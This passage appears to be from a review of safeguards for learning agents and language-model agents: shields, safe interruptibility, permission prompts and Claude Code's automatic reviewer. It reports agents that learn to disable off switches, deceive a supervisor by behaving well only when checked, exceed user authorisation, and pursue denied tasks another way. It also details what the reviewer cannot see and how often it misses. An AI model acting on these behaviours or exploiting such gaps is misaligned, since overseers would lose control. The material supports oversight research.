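| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

The larger tree for situations has 57 nodes, of which 28 are questions and the rest are answers. A person can read 28 questions and notice that one uses the wrong distance, which would be almost impossible in a table with 232,216 entries. The trees could therefore be used to check the model on which every guarantee depends. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations. The trees also work best when an expert supplies useful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest car. An expert who overlooks a danger in the model may also overlook it in the explanation.

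## What the agent learns from being stopped

When a safeguard stops an action, the learning algorithm still has to record something for that step. The action never happened, so the environment provides no outcome for it, and the designer has to decide what to record. This decision affects what the agent proposes next time and what it does if somebody later switches the safeguard off.

### Four ways to record a block

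Suppose the robot in the lava grid has lava to its right and can reach the goal in three moves by going up. The goal still earns 1 point and the lava −200, so with γ = 0.9, going up is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The agent's table of estimated returns again starts at zero, and the safeguard never lets the robot move right. The designer has four options:

- **Penalty for the proposed action:** the safeguard moves the robot up, and the agent records −200 for "right".
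- **Reward of the substituted action:** the safeguard moves the robot up, and the agent records the result of that move under "right".
- **Apparent failure to move, plus a penalty:** the robot stays where it is, and the agent records −200 for "right".
- **Removal from the menu:** the agent cannot choose "right" at all.

After a move up, the robot is two moves from the goal, a position worth 0.9. The table entry for "right" therefore settles at these values:

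| Option | Estimate for "right" | What the agent prefers | If the safeguard is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the proposed action | −200 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −199.19 | Up | Goes up, except when exploring at random |
| Reward of the substituted action | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Up and right equally | Enters the lava on half its visits, if it breaks ties at random |
| Failure to move, plus a penalty | −200 + 0.9 × 0.81 = −199.27 | Up | Goes up, except when exploring at random |
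| Removal from the menu | 0, never updated | Up | Depends on the starting values |

Removal looks harmless here only because 0.81 is more than 0. If every move instead gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave no reward, going up would be worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The 0 for "right", which was never updated, would then be the highest value in the row, so without the safeguard the agent would walk into the lava.

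The untouched entry can also distort learning while the safeguard is on, because neighbouring cells take their values from the best entry in this cell. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore has the update use only the entries for allowed actions.

If the robot fails to move but receives no penalty, "right" is worth 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. The agent still prefers going up, but only because the block wastes a move. The penalty creates the strong aversion. Even that aversion can fade in a neural network, as the Pong experiment on forgetting showed.

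### Why the shield stays on

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the first two options for a shield that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and they keep the shield on after training in both cases. If the agent records a penalty for an unsafe action, its final policy may still include unsafe actions. If it records the substituted action's reward instead, training doesn't discourage it from proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. Proposing them can therefore be part of the best policy.

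An agent that submits a ranking of actions can update several entries after one step. On the larger of the paper's two grids, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. Agents that received penalties or proposed one action at a time ended up with a worse route.

Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite about penalties. They trained five learning algorithms, ten times each, to stabilise a simulated drone. One safeguard replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, and another chose the nearest safe action. With both, the agents earned the most reward and needed the fewest corrections when they recorded the substituted action's reward minus a penalty. These agents also earned more than the average agent without a safeguard. Recording only the action that the drone carried out helped with the nearest-action safeguard but hurt with random replacement.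 Whether a penalty helps therefore seems to depend on the task, so a designer has to try training with and without one.

In a task with few states, the person can eventually stop supervising. Abel and colleagues point out that once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action and a program has stored each block, the program can keep blocking those actions without the person.

### Adding the safeguard only after training

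Developers may prefer to train an agent without a shield in a simulator and add one when they deploy it. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared this with training under the shield from the start. Their five simulated tasks were reaching a finishing line before a deadline, keeping a ball bouncing with few hits, following a car closely without crashing, holding a converter's output near 15 volts, and keeping the volume of oil in a tank within limits.

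Overall, the agents that had trained under the shield performed better. The paper gives the most detail for the car, where a lower cost means closer following:

| When the shield was active | How it chose among safe actions | Cost | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training and afterwards | The agent chose | 6,912 | Not applicable |
| Only afterwards | At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Only afterwards | To minimise corrections | 11,791 | 11.4 |
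| Only afterwards | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Only afterwards | By the agent's own estimates | 11,493 | 14.6 |

Training under the shield lowered the cost by 39 per cent compared with random choice. According to the researchers, an agent trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that conflicts with it. For example, a car that has learned to follow at 5 metres when the shield requires 15 will speed up each time the shield makes it drop back, so the shield has to brake again. The shield that corrected least often also had the highest cost, so a low number of corrections does not show that the agent and the shield work well together.

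Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents without a shield and deducted 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each violation. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out. The shields' safety has strong statistical support but is not proven, because the researchers used simulated samples to estimate what each action could lead to.

### When a stop should teach nothing

An agent can be stopped even when it has chosen well. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to prefer the outside work and never meant the rain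 to be part of the task. An agent that expects interruptions to reduce its reward might even learn to disable the stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. If π is the agent's own policy, it actually behaves according to

π′(a|s) = θ I(s) π_stop(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

Here I(s) is the probability that an interruption is called in state s, π_stop is what the agent does when interrupted, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π_stop, θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still becomes the best policy for the task without interruptions. The agent then acts as if nobody would interrupt it again.

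### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for filling in a table of estimated returns. Both add the reward r to the discounted value of the next state s′, but they measure that value differently:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest entry for s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the entry for the action that the agent actually takes in s′)

An interruption changes the action taken in s′, so it affects Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's.

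Orseau and Armstrong prove that this matters with an example that amounts to two rooms. In room 1, the agent earns 0.9 for each step it stays, or 1 for moving to room 2. In room 2 it earns 1 for each step it stays, but an interruption sends it back to room 1 with nothing. The discount factor is 0.5. If interruptions take effect on half the steps in room 2, the entries for room 1 settle at these values:

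| Method | Stay in room 1 | Move to room 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.9 | 2.0 | Move |
| Sarsa | 1.8 | 1.63 | Stay |

Sarsa learns to avoid the room where interruptions happen. Q-learning keeps going there, although it collects only 1.6 with the interruptions and could collect 1.8 by staying out. An agent that ignores interruptions has to give up the extra 0.2.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When updating its table, the modified version uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

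### The button has to fail sometimes

The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions that always take effect would prevent this, so θ has to stay below 1. Orseau and Armstrong show that a suitable schedule for the n-th visit to a state is

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where ε is the probability of a random action, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. θ does not describe how often a person presses the button. It is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed it.

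With c′ = 1, the agent has a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its 100th visit to a state and a one in a hundred chance on its 10,000th. If every visit leads to a press, it ignores about 19 of the first 100. A smaller c′ makes ignored presses rarer, but their expected number still grows without limit.

This is tolerable for a robot in the rain but not for catastrophic actions. In the lava grid, the theorem requires the robot to enter the lava repeatedly and to be able to come back each time. If the button works every time, the guarantee no longer holds. If the agent also records no penalty for the attempt, it may never learn that the lava is bad. A designer therefore has to separate stops that should leave the agent's estimates unchanged, such as a stop for rain, from stops that should lower its estimate for the blocked action, such as a stop at the edge of the lava.

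Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. This agent learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Here θ rises even more slowly, as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so after a million steps the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions. They present the result as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) calls the work a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept correction.

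The paper leaves open how to handle planned interruptions. If the warehouse shuts down every night at two, the robot should not resist, but it should put down its box first. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to put the box down.

### Which algorithms learn to avoid the overseer

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, but people often press the button because it is wrong. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested this case with a task that an agent could perform in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 and 3. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor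 aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ended up in the version it had not chosen.

They also used two of DeepMind's small test grids. In one, the agent could disable its own off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the simulation task:

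| Algorithm | Behaviour in the simulation task | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with its own next action | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the action actually taken | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Works properly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 | Yes | No |

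An agent that did the job properly everywhere would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward, earned more by deceiving the supervisor. Each algorithm behaved consistently across its 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low reward, because it exploits the flaw openly and the supervisor can see that the reward function needs fixing.

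The results also show that whether an agent ignores interruptions depends on whether its value estimates include their effect. DeepMind's researchers had suggested instead that Q-learning ignores interruptions because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows. But the modified Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them too.

An agent that learns to ignore interruptions may also ignore problems it causes itself. In the whisky environment from "AI Safety Gridworlds", drinking whisky makes the agent move mostly at random. Q-learning treats these random moves as outside interference, so it does not learn to avoid the whisky. It could overlook damage to its own motors for the same reason.

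### From tables to deep networks

The proofs do not carry over to deep networks. In a network, unlike in a table, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. If the safeguard always works, the network also has to extrapolate to what lies beyond the interruption. Even with tables, Langlois and Everitt saw the modified Sarsa switch back and forth between strategies in the off-switch grid, probably because its learning rate was fixed. Orseau and Armstrong also did not know whether all *policy search* methods, which adjust the policy directly, could be made safely interruptible. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which belong to this group, disabled the off switch.

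*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses another difficulty that arises when several agents learn together. If a person keeps stopping one delivery robot, the others may learn to plan around its absence.

During an override, a network with a memory keeps updating that memory with observations from actions that the agent did not choose. Agents that store their values in a table do not have this problem. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to cross a 20-metre square among ten other aircraft. The drone saw its destination only about a tenth of the time, so it had to remember where it was going.

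The researchers flew each route twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In 15 per cent of these pairs, a standard agent collided after it regained control but not in the undisturbed flight. They excluded collisions within 15 steps of the handover, because the override might have left the agent in a bad position. To isolate the effect of memory, they copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one, and collisions increased by 4.6 per cent. Long overrides did the most harm. A single 20-step override turned a successful flight into a failure in 48 per cent of pairs, compared with 30 per cent for four 5-step ones. Erasing the memory at the handover made collisions more frequent, because it also erased information the drone still needed.

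Telling the agent about the override worked better. Conrad and colleagues gave it two extra inputs, its last proposal and whether that proposal had been overridden. Collisions after the handover fell to 4–6 per cent of pairs, depending on the design, and the best design reduced them by 74 per cent. When a human operator did the overriding, failures fell from about 65 per cent to 21–25 per cent, although this test had one operator and 40 flights per design. The simulation was simple and two-dimensional.

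All the agents, including the standard one, had trained with overrides. For each overridden step, the algorithm skipped the update that would have rewarded or punished the agent's proposed action. Skipping the update is a fifth way to record a block, and it suits stops that aren't meant as criticism of the agent.

However, it does not make the agent safely interruptible. The update for earlier steps still includes any reward lost to a later override. In training, overrides began at random times, so the agent could do nothing to avoid them. If people step in only in certain situations, the same algorithm could teach the drone to avoid those situations, or the people. A test like the off-switch grid could show whether this happens.

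## Approving the actions of AI agents at work

Agents built on language models now run commands, send messages and spend money for their users. People supervise them much as they supervise learning agents. A person approves each action, a classifier reviews it in the person's place, or rules written in advance determine whether it is allowed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 such systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 14 followed written policies, and 16 let users limit the agent's access to resources such as folders or networks.

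These safeguards protect against an agent's mistakes while it is in use, and they don't have to train it. When a user denies a command, a language-model agent receives the refusal as text and can try another approach. But unlike a robot that learns from penalties, the agent's underlying model doesn't change, so it may propose the same command another day. The overseer therefore can't count on dangerous proposals becoming rarer, and the safeguard has to remain as effective as it was at the start.

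### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

If an agent needs approval for every action, a programmer who asks it to fix a bug may get separate prompts to run the tests, install a package, delete a temporary folder and run the tests again. Each prompt interrupts the programmer's other work. After enough prompts, people start to click "allow" without reading, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful person would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so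 they do object when they are reading. Some 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle AI agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skim them, and 21 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77 per cent) and at requests they did not expect (64 per cent). These figures are self-reported, so actual attention is probably lower.

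The practitioners' habits are a problem for any program that learns permissions from past clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that a program should not treat it as a lasting preference. A similar problem arises when a system that lets a person take over counts it as approval when they don't.

A denial can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, for instance when it can finish a task without opening a sensitive file. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest separate answers for "don't do this" and "don't attempt anything that needs this".

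### Claude Code's automatic reviewer

In March 2026, Anthropic described a mode in which a language model takes over most of the approving. Every action that the agent proposes falls into one of three tiers:

1. **Harmless tools.** Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. The program suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.
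2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change files in the project folder without a review, on the grounds that the user can inspect and undo such changes with version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It examines the action again only if the first answer is to block, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

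The 2017 blocker of Saunders and colleagues was a forerunner of this design, but it learned from labelled examples, while the reviewer follows written instructions. These include more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and sending internal data elsewhere. The reviewer must also treat whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who writes "clean up my branches" has not authorised the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

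The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. Withholding the output protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A separate program scans the output for such instructions and warns the agent about them. With this information withheld, the reviewer sometimes lacks facts it needs. If an agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

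After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and returns control to the person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program ends the session.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

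| | False-alarm rate, ordinary work | Miss rate, real cases | Miss rate, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Reducing one type of error usually increases the other, and here Anthropic chose fewer interruptions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the system blocks one in 250 harmless actions on average.

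The false-alarm rate is more reliable than the miss rate. The false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent is about 40 actions out of 10,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. The miss rate of 17 per cent is about nine cases out of 52, with an interval of about 9 to 30 per cent. If an agent proposes five dangerous actions and misses are independent, the reviewer has a 39 per cent chance of stopping all five at the measured miss rate. That chance would be 62 per cent if the miss rate were 9 per cent, and 17 per cent if it were 30 per cent.

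The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the cases. Each came from a session in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for an automatic reviewer to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic called the reviewer a large improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

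### People against the reviewer

That careful group may be small. For the August report, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

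The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Part of the testers' fall could be a selection effect, since those who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest.

It might seem that a person and a reviewer together would catch nearly everything. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people stopped only six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

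| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the program had blocked a command whenever either of them objected, it would have caught

137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 943 / 1,053 ≈ 89.6 per cent

The person adds little more than half a percentage point, partly because the testers caught so few commands. They also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, stopping only 5.2 per cent of them, compared with 14.6 per cent of those it blocked. Had their errors been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six.

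The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a reviewer beside them. Someone who saw only a handful of doubtful requests a day might read them more carefully, or might trust the reviewer and read them less carefully. The experiment did not test people working with a reviewer or seeing so few requests.

The experiment had more than a thousand testers, so its main weaknesses lie in its design rather than in chance. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong click could not damage anything of their own, and nobody warned them that checking commands mattered. Each saw one planted command that was meant to be obvious, so the results are weak evidence about the subtler cases, of which the reviewer missed 17 per cent. Anthropic, which sells the product, reports no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either side. A reviewer that blocked every command would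 have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent has to be judged alongside a false-alarm rate from a different test.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4 per cent of those with the reviewer.

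This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the reviewed ones were flagged, there would be about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and about seven with the reviewer, even though the percentage is lower with the reviewer. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the systems flag each kind of session.

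To test the reviewer against deliberate attacks, Apollo Research inserted artificial ones into real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models working with the reviewer, while 5.8 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review of its Codex agent. However, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without a reviewer, so this test cannot measure how much protection the reviewer adds.

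In a post on his weblog, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He doubts that any reviewer can stop an agent from following a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions when one of the packages they name is malicious. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

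Anthropic made the reviewer the default for individual and team subscribers in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code have used it by default on every plan since version 2.1.283. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Rules that people write for themselves

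Standing rules should let people apply their own judgement without the fatigue of repeated approvals, because they decide once, before the work starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

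One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. Before the day began, people in the third group set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information. Each rule was "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Actions outside these categories, such as adding a trip to the calendar, ran automatically.

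| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, the blocking rate of people with their own rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference is no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrects for the number of comparisons. The model in the automated group referred all seven excess actions to the person, so that group's figure of 53.9 per cent reflects decisions by people who received fewer routine prompts, not by a reviewer that blocks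 actions itself.

The rules had so little effect because most of them, 114 of the 140 that people wrote, were "ask" rules, which left the decision until the assistant asked for approval. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "automatically" rule.

People who set their own rules approved 67 per cent of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. If they had also approved 40 per cent, they would have blocked about 61 per cent of all excess actions, slightly more than the other group did. Their higher approval rate therefore accounts for the whole gap in blocked actions, though the study cannot establish why they approved more. Some of the difference in approval rates could be due to selection, because people who object strongly to an action choose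 "never" and are not asked about it. But this group's total share of blocked excess actions includes those blocked by "never" rules, and it is still the lowest of all the groups.

Private information is the clearest case, because no task that day required it. A "never" rule would have blocked both intrusions without getting in the way of any task. Ten of the 35 people chose "never", two chose "automatically" and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. Before the task, everyone had also said what they would want in similar situations. In 56 cases, a person with an "ask" rule had earlier answered "never" about the matching action, and in 24 of these they approved it anyway.

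In mixed categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. A rule about new recipients or amounts above $20 might separate required actions from those that should be blocked better than a rule about all messages or all spending, but Yan did not test narrower rules. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well they are protected.

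Yan first assigned people to the groups at random and later recruited more people only for the group with its own rules. The results are similar in the original random sample, with gaps of 25 and 19 points. The study simulated a single day in about eleven minutes, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

### Why people did better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's

People who approved every action stopped 59.6 per cent of the excess actions in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

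More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day went too far, so anyone paying attention soon learned to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many routine ones. They also saw more prompts, in some cases over 50, compared with 18 in Yan's simulation. But the number of prompts can't fully explain why they stopped so few planted commands, because even early in a session they stopped only about 17 per cent.

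Yan's participants also had nothing to do except supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers were working on a coding task. Yan's instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant, and each prompt described the action in everyday words, with the amount or recipient. Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in the text of a command. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about an assistant that buys extras or reads private messages without being asked, which may have made them more wary.

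People also differ on what counts as a mistake. Almost anyone would consider deleting the wrong database a mistake, but some people are glad if an assistant calls the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 people in the group that approved everything allowed that call. Excluding the call, the group stopped 68 per cent of the excess actions. Some of the remaining approvals may also have reflected real preferences rather than lapses of attention.

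Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. Anthropic's low figure is the more relevant warning for an overseer who watches an agent run hundreds of mostly harmless commands. Yan's experiment is closer to using an assistant that asks a few plain questions a day.

### Showing the consequence of an action

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action, because the danger may not be visible in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file named "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file would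 break the user's condition.

The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each person used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's conditions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
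| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the example, the last version states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. This version links to the steps that support both statements but leaves the decision to the person.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Also stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. People may also do worse when only one request in a thousand is malicious, and a prompt that takes twice as long to answer may then tire them sooner.

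The statement is only as reliable as the program that tracks where each file came from. When Hossain and colleagues tested this program separately, it detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, the number of malicious runs in which an agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

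Another approach is to run the command first and decide afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common programming command that clears out old build files. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Neither a person nor a model can tell from the command's text which it will remove.

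The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the internet disconnected. It then gives a language model a short report of what the command changed, which secrets it read and what it tried to contact. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With Caper, 6.7 per cent of 682 tasks with a built-in danger ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems, including Claude Code's reviewer. On 102 tasks where the danger was hidden inside a tool, 7.8 per cent ended in harm with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the other systems. Each of these 102 tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1 per cent of the twins. It therefore allowed fewer harmful actions and blocked fewer harmless ones, while systems that read only the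 text tended to block both the dangerous command and its twin.

The method suits actions that a computer can undo. Restoring a snapshot can recover a deleted file but can't reverse a sent email or a payment, so Caper disconnects the internet during the trial run. A command can also leave behind something that does harm later, and the report may not make that obvious.

Practitioners already consider whether they can undo an action. Salerno and colleagues found that 69 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend telling users in the prompt whether and how they can reverse an action, and warning them more strongly when they cannot.

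### When nobody has stated the limits

An approver, whether a person or a model, also has to know what the user meant to allow. AmPermBench, an independent stress test of Claude Code's reviewer, has 128 tasks in which this is partly unclear. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel some old computing jobs while colleagues' jobs with similar names are running. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed were carried out. One reason was that agents made some changes by editing project files, which the reviewer does not check. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer let through 70 per cent of those it should have blocked.

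These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The difference shows how much a miss rate depends on the tasks, so a buyer needs to know which tasks were tested to interpret a single percentage.

In November 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The three reviewers let through between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that went too far. Stronger models did not solve the problem because the reviewers usually had no stated limit to enforce. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that forbade them appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

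They then added one sentence to each request with the missing limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a certain person and project. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
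| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both rates fell because the reviewers had information they had lacked before. The agents also behaved better, and none of the three proposed a forbidden action when they repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence.

The exact percentages are less certain than the direction, because Claude Code's agent had proposed only 24 forbidden actions, and its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them when given the same requests three times. An overseer testing such a reviewer should therefore run each case several times.

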